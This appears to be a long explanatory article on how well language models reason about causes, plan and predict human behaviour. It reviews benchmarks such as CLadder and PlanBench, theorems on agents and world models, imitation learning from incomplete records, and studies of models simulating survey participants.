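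Two models trained on the benchmark itself scored well, but they had learned what the problems looked like more than how to solve them. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar report that RoBERTa, a small language model, scored 94.7 after fine-tuning but only 55.5 when the researchers reworded the problems. GPT-3 fell from 85.5 to 47.0 when they changed the letters used for the variables.

### How much a high score on CLadder means

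*CLadder*, also by Jin and colleagues, covers all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. A program picks a causal diagram and a set of probabilities, turns them into a short story with a yes-or-no question, and computes the answer. Some stories use nonsense words. Because the program can produce new questions, a model can be tested on ones it can't have memorised.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions. GPT-3.5 answered 55.5% correctly, little better than guessing, and GPT-4 answered 71.0%. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, got 81.4%, or 94.7% when it could reason before answering.

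Clarke and colleagues then found that much simpler programs could also do well. A random forest, a basic statistical classifier, scored 86.8% after training on crude features such as the length of the question and whether the first probability in it was larger than the second. Many CLadder questions about the effect of a treatment come down to comparing the probability of the outcome with and without the treatment. Applied to the patient files, this shortcut treats P(recovers | takes the drug) as if it were P(recovers | do(takes the drug)). A test of interventions should expose this confusion, but the shortcut nearly always gave the right answer in the generated questions.

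They also removed information that the questions seem to require. Without the causal diagram and the background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When some or all of the probabilities were missing, which made the answer impossible to compute, the models still scored 11 to 21 percentage points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

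Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models were most likely trained on CLadder questions and learned the patterns its generator produces. They make a strong case that a high CLadder score alone isn't evidence of causal reasoning, but their explanation for the scores is less certain. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 points, more than one would expect if it were only recognising patterns. A careful reader without the diagram might also assume that there is no confounder and compare the two probabilities, so the small drop in scores when the diagram was removed doesn't prove that the models ignored it when it was there.

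Their results on another benchmark, CounterBench, are also hard to interpret. Every OpenAI model they tried, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%. The models may lack a general method for counterfactuals. But a problem with the one-word answer format or the answer key could also explain why models released years apart, which differ widely on most tests, scored about the same.

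Familiar variable names still help most models. *Caliper* (2026) replaced the names in three causal benchmarks with placeholders and left the causal structure and probabilities unchanged. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 40 model-benchmark combinations it counted, which covered models from small ones to frontier models of 2024 to 2026. But on CLadder, GPT-5.5 with reasoning did about as well on the nonsense stories (94.1%) as on the others, so models that reason at length may depend less on names.

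These benchmarks put everything a model needs into the prompt. They measure whether it can calculate with causes, but predicting what happens to the beans also requires knowledge from training. Tests that require both are harder. *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* (2025) found that GPT-4o sometimes ignored a changed premise and sometimes relied on it too much, and that fine-tuning helped only slightly. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asks for long answers to open what-if questions, in which one change affects several interacting mechanisms. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1. Models did better on scientific and technical questions, where the mechanisms are more stable.

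The newest models do much better when they can analyse data and the task is clear. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, GPT-6 passed 96.1% of one set of causal tasks and 90.4% of another, while GPT-5.5 passed 81.0% and 69.0%.

### A made-up world written out as text

None of these tests shows whether training on text gives a model mechanisms that it can combine, because nobody knows exactly what text the models were trained on. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, avoids this problem by creating both the world and the training text.

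The researchers generated a world with a known causal diagram, in which each variable was true or false depending on its direct causes. They wrote descriptions of events in this world, fine-tuned language models on them, and then tested the models. The rules were not in the prompt, so a model had to learn them from accounts of what happened, much as it learns about the real world in pretraining.

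An imaginary watermill can illustrate the three kinds of test. Its wheel turns if the sluice is open and the river is high, and a bell rings if the wheel turns.

- *Simple prediction* asks what happens in a given situation. If the sluice is open and the river is high, does the wheel turn?
- *Association* asks what one fact indicates about another. If the bell is ringing, is the river high?
- *Intervention* asks what happens when someone changes something. If the miller jams the wheel, does the bell ring, and does the river fall?

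The researchers also varied the mix of training examples, which let them trace each ability to the data behind it. The models learned individual mechanisms, and they could handle a shift in conditions if the training text included some examples from the new conditions. But they struggled to combine mechanisms into new causal chains, to handle new kinds of scenario, and to apply what they had learned in one type of task to a related one. In the mill, a model like this would have learned that opening the sluice turns the wheel and that turning the wheel rings the bell, but it might fail when asked whether opening the sluice rings the bell. The researchers concluded that models store local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the whole.

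The study also offers an explanation for the mixed benchmark results. Models with large and varied training data have seen examples close to most test questions, so they do well without being able to generalise systematically.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it comes from fine-tuning, which adds facts about a small world to an already pretrained network. In pretraining, the same mechanism appears in thousands of settings, often combined with others. The small network that Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained from scratch on clean synthetic data did generalise to new counterfactual questions, so training a network on prediction doesn't necessarily prevent it from combining things it learned separately.

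### What an agent needs to know to cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent must have learned a causal model if it keeps its *regret* low under a large enough set of distribution shifts. Regret is how far the agent's average score falls short of the best possible score. A distribution shift here is an intervention on the environment, such as setting a variable or changing how often it takes some value.

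The proof shows how to infer the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose a program scores one point each time it correctly forecasts whether a patient will recover, and its forecasts don't affect the patient. A tester who can't look inside the program wants to know whether it has learned Model A, in which the drug works, or Model B, in which it does nothing.

1. The tester describes a shift to the program. With probability q, doctors give the patient the drug. Otherwise the patient catches a second infection and stays ill.
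2. The patient's chance of recovery is then 0.9q under Model A and 0.5q under Model B.
3. The best forecast is "recovers" whenever that chance is above one half. Under Model A this happens once q passes 0.56. Under Model B it never happens.
4. The tester raises q from 0 to 1 and notes where the forecast changes. Dividing 0.5 by that value gives the recovery rate with the drug. Here 0.5/0.56 is about 0.9, so the program has learned Model A.
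5. The tester then does the same for patients who don't get the drug. If that recovery rate is different, the drug affects recovery.

Richens and Everitt showed that the answers to similar questions about every relevant variable, including any hidden common causes, determine the whole causal diagram and all its probabilities. The result covers every variable that influences the agent's score and holds in almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how much the score varies but never its average.

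The result also holds approximately for imperfect agents. If the program may lose up to 0.05 points per forecast, its forecast could switch at any q between 0.53 and 0.58, so the tester would estimate a recovery rate between 0.86 and 0.95. When regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it, and very weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can keep its regret low.

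The theorem links robustness to the limits of observation. The patient files fit both models equally well, so a program trained only on those files could pass this test only by luck.

The theorem applies only to agents whose decisions do not influence the environment, which excludes robots and most software agents. The agent must also do well under every mixture of such interventions.

### Goals that take many steps

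Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents whose actions change their surroundings. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can see which one it is in. They also assume that each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent's goals are sequences of steps, or a choice between sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. The better choice depends on how likely the repair is to succeed, so the robot's choice carries information about that probability.

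The proof treats such choices as bets. Suppose a robot has to tighten the same bolt 100 times, and each time the bolt either holds or slips. Before it starts, the robot must press one of two buttons to bet that the bolt will hold at most k times or more than k times. If the bolt really holds 70% of the time, a perfect robot bets on "more than k" for every k up to 69 and on "at most k" from 70 upwards. The tester takes the point where the bets switch, 70 out of 100, as the probability. Similar bets about every other state, action and outcome give a complete table of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome from each state, which is a world model.

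For imperfect agents, let n be the *depth* of the goals, meaning the number of steps in the longest sequence. Let δ be the failure rate, so that the agent achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the true probability of an outcome, the error of the tester's estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The bolt bet has a depth of 201, with one step for the commitment and two for each of the 100 attempts. With δ = 0.1, the estimate of 0.70 is within about 0.05 of the truth. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must still be about that accurate if it maintains that success rate on goals of depth 2,001. Even agents that often fail at long goals therefore need an accurate model.

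Rare events are an exception. If the bolt snaps once in 1,000 attempts, the formula for an agent with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 201 allows an error of about 0.003, three times the probability of a snap. Such an agent can perform well without having learned that the bolt ever snaps.

Short-sighted agents are another exception. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is good only at goals it can reach with its next action, no one can usefully estimate each action's chance of success from the agent's choices. To choose well, the agent only needs to know which action is more likely to succeed, and that ranking is the same whether the chances are 70% and 60% or 20% and 10%.

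### Agents that cannot see everything

These proofs assumed that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and can see the whole state of its environment. Two papers from 2026 relax these assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that agents can't avoid learning their environment by choosing at random. An agent can randomise between two bets, but it does much worse that way when one bet is much better than the other, so its preferences can still be used to estimate the probabilities. The result requires a failure rate below one half, and the estimate is less accurate than for an agent that doesn't randomise. Cifuentes also extended the theorem to environments the agent can only partly see, and showed that the theorem needs far fewer kinds of goal.

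*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to have low regret on average, instead of competence at every goal. It shows that when part of the environment is hidden, such an agent needs memory. Suppose a robot can't see whether a bolt's thread has worn away. If the wrench slipped on the last attempt, the next one is more likely to fail, although the bolt looks the same. To bet well on the next attempt, an agent must remember whether the wrench slipped. But its choices don't reveal the hidden mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce exactly the same observations.

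An agent that sees everything may still not have learned what causes what. In the earlier example of a building with a main switch, ten relays and ten lamps, suppose the agent can only flip the main switch. It can predict perfectly that everything will go on or off together, but it has learned nothing about which relay controls which lamp. Nayebi makes the general point that a table of transitions need not identify causal links between things that change at the same moment. The table covers only the interventions that the agent's own actions make, which here don't include forcing a single relay off.

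The table also doesn't settle counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it. Like the results of a randomised trial, it gives only the chance of each outcome after each action.

### From the theorems to language models

The theorems apply to any agent that performs well enough, whatever its design and whether it learned from text, logs of interaction or practice. They therefore don't show how well an agent can learn from text. An agent trained only on text would have to contain the model if it met the conditions, but the theorems don't imply that such an agent exists.

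"Contain" here means only that a tester could work out the model from the agent's choices. The network doesn't need a separate part that simulates the world, and a huge table listing the right action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. In practice, a stock of answers and a model differ in size. Someone could force each of the building's ten relays on, force it off or leave it alone, which gives 59,049 combinations. A system could store the result of each one, or it could store the 100 facts about which wires exist and work out the results. A network with limited weights can't store every case for a world with many variables, so a broadly competent one would be more likely to store the mechanisms.

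Language models clearly don't meet the conditions for the world as a whole. The models in the synthetic-world study failed on shifts that their training text hadn't covered, and GPT-5.5 still made many mistakes on open what-if questions. The conditions are easier to approach in narrower worlds. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* tested GPT-style networks that had learned only from records of chess and Othello games played by people trying to win. When given sequences of random legal moves instead, the networks were likely to produce legal next moves for at least some sequences. But a game record lists every move, and the rules never change. Accounts of kitchens and hospitals leave out much of what happened, so a model that learned from them may have learned the mechanisms behind some situations and only statements about others.

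## What is lost when a model learns planning from written plans?

Planning means choosing a series of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. It takes some knowledge of what each action does and a way to compare options and reject the bad ones. People do most of this comparing before they write anything down, so a published plan mostly contains the option they chose.

Suppose a cyclist posts her plan for a weekend on an island, which lists the 7:40 train on Friday, the noon ferry and two nights at the harbour hostel. She had first picked a later, cheaper train, then noticed it would arrive after the last ferry that carries bicycles. She had also phoned the hostel to check that it had a bike shed. She leaves all of this out of the post. Readers can repeat her trip from the list, but if the noon ferry breaks down, the list won't help them decide whether to wait for the next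 one. If she had missed the ferry and spent the night in a car park, she might never have posted anything.

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, observed that most training data shows the outcome of a decision without the process that led to it, and rarely includes useful mistakes. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, similarly described web text as the compressed result of a much longer thought process.

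The cyclist's post leaves out reasoning, which a capable reader might reconstruct. It also leaves out facts that no reader could work out from the list, such as which ferries carry bicycles.

### Copying a doctor from her notes

A model can seem to copy a planner perfectly and still fail because the written record omits facts the planner used. Suppose half of a doctor's patients have a certain symptom, she treats only those patients, and 90% of all her patients recover. Her notes record who was treated and who recovered, but not who had the symptom.

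A program trained to copy her from the notes can learn that she treats half of her patients, but not which half. To match the notes, it treats each patient with probability one half. Suppose patients who get the wrong decision (treatment without the symptom, or no treatment with it) recover only 10% of the time.

| The copier's patients | Share | Recover |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom, treated | 25% | 90% |
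| Symptom, not treated | 25% | 10% |
| No symptom, treated | 25% | 10% |
| No symptom, not treated | 25% | 90% |

Overall recovery falls from 90% to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%.

No comparison with the notes would reveal the problem. A language model trained on them would minimize its loss by giving "treated" a probability of 0.5. It would also predict a 90% recovery rate for its own patients, because 90% of the doctor's patients recover in the notes. Since treated and untreated patients recover equally often in the notes, a reader might conclude that the treatment does nothing.

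A different treatment rate wouldn't help, since treating everyone or no one also leads to 50% recovery. But if the doctor had added the symptom to each note, the copier could have matched her 90% recovery rate.

### When a learner can match an expert

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when a learner can succeed by copying an expert who sees more than it does. In their example, a program uses drone footage of a motorway to learn when to accelerate. The footage shows the positions and speeds of the cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which human drivers also watch. In a simplified version where every variable is on or off, the human driver always scores 1, while a program that exactly copies the driver's recorded behaviour scores 0.5 on average.

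Copying an expert provably works if the learner sees everything the expert's choice depends on and no hidden factor affects both the choice and the result. It also works under a weaker condition, where the learner sees variables that account for every link between the choice and the result except the effect of the choice itself. If the learner has only the records and a diagram of what causes what, no condition weaker than this second one can guarantee success in every system that fits the diagram. Copying can still work in particular cases, depending on the exact numbers in the records.

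The doctor's notes fail this test because the symptom affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers. Suppose instead that she had treated people whenever the pharmacy happened to have the drug in stock. Her notes could then leave out whether the drug was in stock without harm, because that affects recovery only through the treatment. A copier that treated the same share of patients at random would do as well as she did.

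Knowing the effects of each action is not always enough either. A randomised trial among the doctor's patients would correctly find that 50% recover with the treatment and 50% without it, but this would not help the copier match her. Zhang and colleagues give their own example, in which the effect of every choice can be worked out from the records, yet no learner can match the expert.

Later work also deals with noise that neither the expert nor the learner can see. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, used the earlier parts of each recorded run to correct for it. Their method beat existing ones on simulated control tasks.

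Text has an advantage over drone footage here because writers can mention what they saw. For example, "She had a rash, so I gave her the drug" states a variable that would otherwise be hidden. A model that learns from written plans gets this information, which it needs to choose correctly, only when writers include their reasons.

### When more information makes a copier worse

A copier can also fail by using information it should ignore. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. Network A sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B sees the same pictures with the dashboard covered.

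In the recordings, the light reliably shows that the driver is braking, so network A learns to brake when the light is on. Network B has to learn from things like a pedestrian in the road. Both predict the recorded driver's actions well. But when network A drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network has learned to brake only when the light is on. The researchers used the term *causal misidentification*, also known as *causal confusion*, for this error of treating an effect of the expert's action as its cause.

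They showed the same problem in simple video games by printing the player's previous action in a corner of the screen. In Pong, networks given this number predicted the expert's moves better but played worse. They also cited an earlier experiment in a realistic driving simulation that compared a network given the car's recent path with one that was not. The network given the path predicted recorded driving better, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions on average, although collisions varied a lot between runs.

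Testing on more recordings can't reveal this error, because the light and the braking occur together there too. De Haan and colleagues proposed correcting it by intervention. They trained a network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset either by letting the network act and scoring the results, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the subsets led to different actions.

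Written plans may also encourage a model to rely on things that merely occur together. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied planning as route-finding on a map. They proved that if a model's next step depends only on its current place and its destination, imitation training ends with the model taking each step as often as the training routes did from the same place to the same destination. If no training route had that combination of place and destination, training does not constrain the model's output.

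Suppose some training routes to Leeds go from York to Selby, and some routes to Hull go through Selby, but no route to Hull passes through York. A person asked to get from York to Hull would join the two pieces. Imitation in this setting does not train the model to do this. The experiments used a single-layer network, so large language models may well be better at joining pieces.

### Stacking blocks

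The best-known test of planning in language models is *PlanBench*, which a group at Arizona State University introduced in 2022. Its main task is a puzzle in which a hand must turn one arrangement of blocks on a table into another, lifting one block at a time and only blocks with nothing on top of them. A disguised version keeps the rules but replaces the names of the actions and conditions with unrelated words, so that a solver can't rely on having read about stacking.

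Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported results on 600 problems with three to five blocks. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did best among ordinary language models, which are trained on text and then on human ratings, and solved 62.6%. No ordinary model reached 5% on the disguised problems. GPT-4 solved only 10% even when given a key for translating the disguised words back. A conventional planning program solved every problem, taking about a quarter of a second on each.

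OpenAI's o1-preview, which the company had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When the names were random strings, it solved 37.3%. It solved only 23.6% of 110 longer problems. Of 100 problems with no solution, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and produced a full, impossible plan for 54.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, updated 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new tasks modelled on an international planning competition. The eight types of task include block-stacking, transport and the box-pushing game Sokoban, and some block problems involve hundreds of blocks. The disguised versions use random strings. A program checked every plan.

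| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) labels results from an earlier version of this study as PlanBench, although PlanBench's own block problems are far easier.

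Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised a disguised puzzle from its structure, as when it identified Sokoban without any familiar words. It did this consistently for four of the eight types of task, so text about those puzzles may have helped. But it never recognised the other four, and on those it solved 141 tasks without the disguise and only 7 fewer with it.

Familiar wording matters more for weaker models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, the same 40 block problems with more and more of the names replaced. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The solutions stayed the same, so the wording alone caused the drop, though its exact size is uncertain with only 40 problems.

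### Imitation or later training?

Most of the gains probably came from training after pretraining. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 to OpenAI's training for problems that require reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that o1 was a modified GPT-4o with reinforcement learning added. GPT-4o had solved at most 35.5% of the ordinary block problems. Neither comparison is controlled, since OpenAI may have changed several things between models.

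Wang and colleagues' theory suggests why this training would help. If a model gets a score of 1 for a correct route and 0 for any other, basic reinforcement learning is mathematically the same as imitating only its own correct attempts. The advantage comes from exploring, because some of those attempts are routes that weren't in the training set. On a map of block arrangements, their small network missed some rare moves when trained by imitation, and networks trained by reinforcement learned the possible moves better.

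Reasoning models also write out the deliberation that published plans omit. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was. Summaries of its reasoning list the blocks on top of each block it has to reach. It found the shortest plan for some problems with over 100 blocks to rearrange, while the conventional planners failed at about 25 within their limits. When each tower contained two of the required blocks, so that the order of clearing mattered, its valid plans were 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

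Pretraining still contributed to these results. In block puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and rebuilt from there, a well-known strategy that it could have learned from text. Later training seems to have made models much better at carrying out such strategies without mistakes.

Some planning skills have improved less than others. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion weights on eight types of planning question. Larger size and longer reasoning helped models work out whether an action is possible and what it changes, but hardly helped them judge which situations can ever arise or which conditions every successful plan must meet on the way. Written plans may be part of the reason, since they list the situations a plan passes through but not those that can never arise. Huang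 and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and much larger models may not have the same weakness.

### When people write the process down

Plenty of text does record the process of planning. Textbooks explain the steps of worked solutions. Forum threads contain failed attempts and the replies that corrected them, and software project histories include changes that programmers later reversed, often with a note on why.

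Gandhi and colleagues used a number game called Countdown to show that imitation can teach planning from records like these if they are complete enough. Given 3, 5, 8 and 20 and a target of 57, a player could write 20 × 3 = 60, 60 + 5 = 65, 65 − 8 = 57. Someone searching for this answer might first try 20 + 8 = 28, find that 3 and 5 can't turn 28 into 57, and go back.

"Stream of Search" compares two small networks trained from scratch on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. One network learned from 500,000 clean solutions and the other from 500,000 searches, including the wrong turns. Only about 57% of the searches reached the target, so the second network saw far fewer correct answers, but it solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the first. Both learned only by predicting the next token.

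Computer programs wrote those searches and recorded every step, but human records have gaps. Textbook authors usually print only the solution that worked. People who ask for help on a forum sometimes end the thread with "never mind, fixed it", without saying how. A project's history leaves out ideas that a programmer dropped before saving a version.

Models can fill in some of these gaps. Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini insert the missing background and reasoning between passages of mathematical web pages, then trained a small model on the result. It scored 25.4% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 5.74% for the same model trained on the same amount of raw text. Some of this gain may have come from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge of mathematics. But a small model that wrote the additions itself also improved over three rounds of training, so models can reconstruct part of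 the process from the finished text.

Missing steps are easier to recover in mathematics because they follow from what is on the page. A model that filled in the doctor's notes the same way could write a plausible reason for each treatment, but it still couldn't tell which patients had the symptom.

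## Do models learn how people behave, or how people describe their behaviour?

A doctor's notes may leave out the symptom, but they record what she did. Much of what people write about human behaviour is a less direct record. Text mixes what people do, what they say they do, and what characters do in stories.

Different kinds of text give different accounts of what people do when they find a wallet in the street. The log at a lost-property office shows how many people hand wallets in. In surveys and forum threads, people state what they would do, and few admit that they would keep the cash. In a novel, the finder keeps it and his life falls apart, because handing it in would make a dull story. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing each kind of text in its own way, as with the anecdotes and trial reports about the herbal remedy. But a user who asks what most people would do with a lost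 wallet wants the number from the log, and the question resembles a survey question. Logs are also much scarcer than opinions, which is another case of reporting bias.

### Why people misreport themselves

*Social desirability* is the tendency to give answers that other people will approve of. For example, more people tell pollsters that they voted than actually voted. What other people approve of depends on the time and place. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. Six months later he wrote to ask the same businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90% of those that replied said no. The comparison is imperfect because the person who answered the letter may not have served the couple. Still, someone who had read only the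 letters would have expected well over 200 refusals.

People also give wrong reasons for their actions without meaning to mislead anyone. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had played any part. If those shoppers had written reviews, a model trained on the reviews would have learned that people choose stockings for their quality.

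### Predicting which gamble people choose

Experiments on gambling can directly test whether a model has learned what people do, because psychologists have large records of real choices. Suppose someone can have $6 for certain or a 5% chance of $100. The gamble's *expected value*, its average payoff over many tries, is 0.05 × $100 = $5, so a person who always maximised expected value would take the $6. Many people prefer the gamble. They tend to seek risk when there is a small chance of a gain, as with lottery tickets, and avoid it when there is a small chance of a loss, which is why they buy insurance.

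Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five chat models to predict what a person would choose in each of 9,831 such choices. The choices came from an existing dataset in which at least 15 people had answered each one. Developers had trained the models on text and then on human preferences. The table shows how closely the models' predictions, made with step-by-step reasoning, followed expected value and people's actual choices.

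| | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | |

The strongest models wrongly predicted that people would choose almost exactly as expected value recommends. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier. The best description of GPT-4 Turbo's answers in that case was that it sometimes weighed the probabilities properly and sometimes ignored them.

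The comparison exaggerates the gap a little because each reasoned prediction names one option, as the expected-value rule does, while the human data give the share of people who chose each option, such as 60% choosing the gamble. But the results were similar when the researchers asked for shares. When they asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had done.

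The second experiment reversed the task. Participants in an earlier study had ranked 47 choices that someone else made between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Choosing that sweet over two others together, for example, is stronger evidence than choosing it over one. They made these inferences almost exactly as if the chooser were perfectly rational. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs, or 0.87 when the items were electric shocks.

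So the models' picture of people resembles people's picture of one another. Simulated people may seem so convincing because readers who check them against intuition make the same mistake as the models. The researchers didn't compare the models' predictions about gambles with people's predictions about the same ones, but they cite an earlier finding that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they really are.

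It is less clear where the models got this picture. Liu and colleagues suggest that editors remove mistakes and fallacies from published writing, and that people who rate a model's answers may reward those that match how they expect others to behave. Step-by-step reasoning may also contribute, because a model that has just calculated which option is better may then predict that a person would choose it. The prediction for monkeys suggests this isn't the whole explanation, since the models could do the same calculation there.

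The tests date from 2024, and newer results are mixed. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models experiments that psychologists and economists designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on tasks about preferences, but often gave the rational answer on tasks about beliefs. Textbooks describe classic experiments like these, so a model may have learned their results from text, which it can't do for the results of thousands of arbitrary gambles.

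### Games against other players

Models also differ from people when the outcome depends on what others do. In the *beauty contest* game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50, so a player who thinks one step ahead picks 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22. Continuing this reasoning leads to 0, the *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody gains by changing their number alone, but people usually stop after a step or two.

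*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compared language models with people in such games. The models were consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to the equilibrium than people were. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), larger models reason more steps ahead, and beyond a certain size they move towards the equilibrium and away from human play.

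The same paper covers a *public goods* game, in which each player decides how much to pay into a pot that the organiser increases and shares out equally. People usually contribute less as the rounds go by. The models' contributions didn't decline at any size, which the paper attributes to a failure to revise their beliefs about the other players during the game. People who keep contributing while others take advantage are more common in descriptions of how people ought to behave than in laboratories. But later training could also produce this pattern if raters prefer models that sound generous.

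Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025, *PNAS*) tested models on a related game, in which a player wins a bonus by requesting exactly one unit of money less than the opponent. Nearly all the models and methods they tried failed to reproduce the spread of human choices, and they advised caution about using models in place of people.

### Simulated people in survey experiments

Many social scientists would still like to use models as stand-ins for human subjects, because real ones are slow and expensive to recruit. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, July 2026) reports a test of this on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers gave GPT-4 an imaginary participant's profile, including age, education and party, along with the material that real participants saw and the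 answer scale. They simulated many participants in each condition and took the difference between the conditions' average answers as the predicted effect.

The predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), an earlier version of the study, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects. Accuracy stayed high for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorised the results.

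The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, as Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, pointed out in a commentary. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. The error matters when researchers use the prediction to decide how many people to recruit. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a study planned around twice the real effect has a quarter of the participants it needs. Its chance of detecting the real effect drops from the usual target of 80% to about 29%. People who forecast experiments also overestimate effects, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz.

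*Can AI replace human subjects?* used GPT-4 as the participant in 154 published psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Only about 19% of the confidence intervals estimated from its answers contained the original effect size, and most of its effects were larger than the original ones. Where the original experiment had found no effect, GPT-4 produced a statistically significant one about 72% of the time. This resembles the causal illusions in the drug task, though some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect.

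The surveys in these tests mostly measure what people say. An American who reads a message about climate policy and moves from 4 to 5 on a scale has reported an attitude, and forum posts and opinion polls are full of such reports. A model can predict self-reports well even when they measure nothing of interest, as in a study described in TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*. GPT-4 wrote questionnaires from a psychiatric manual and an astrology textbook, then predicted the average answer to each question. Its predictions correlated with the answers of 600 people at 0.71 for the psychiatric questions and 0.85 for the astrological ones.

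Predictions of behaviour outside surveys seem to be weaker, but the evidence is harder to interpret. The *Nature* study also covered 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, and taz reports that GPT-4 was much less accurate on these large studies with field experiments. Pooled expert forecasts were no better, so the task may simply be harder. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) had models predict the results of 276 field experiments in economics, and *The AI interviewer* gives the accuracy as about 78%. Performance was worse where gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved. People have strong reasons to say one thing and do another on these subjects, although the models may also have been trained on less text about the groups concerned.

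### Averages and individuals

A model can predict a group's average without reproducing the differences among its members. If 60% of people choose one option, simulated participants that always pick the more popular option will all choose it. When the researchers had models reason step by step about 1,000 of the choices between gambles, repeated runs gave the same answer every time, even at a setting meant to vary the output, while the real participants disagreed with one another.

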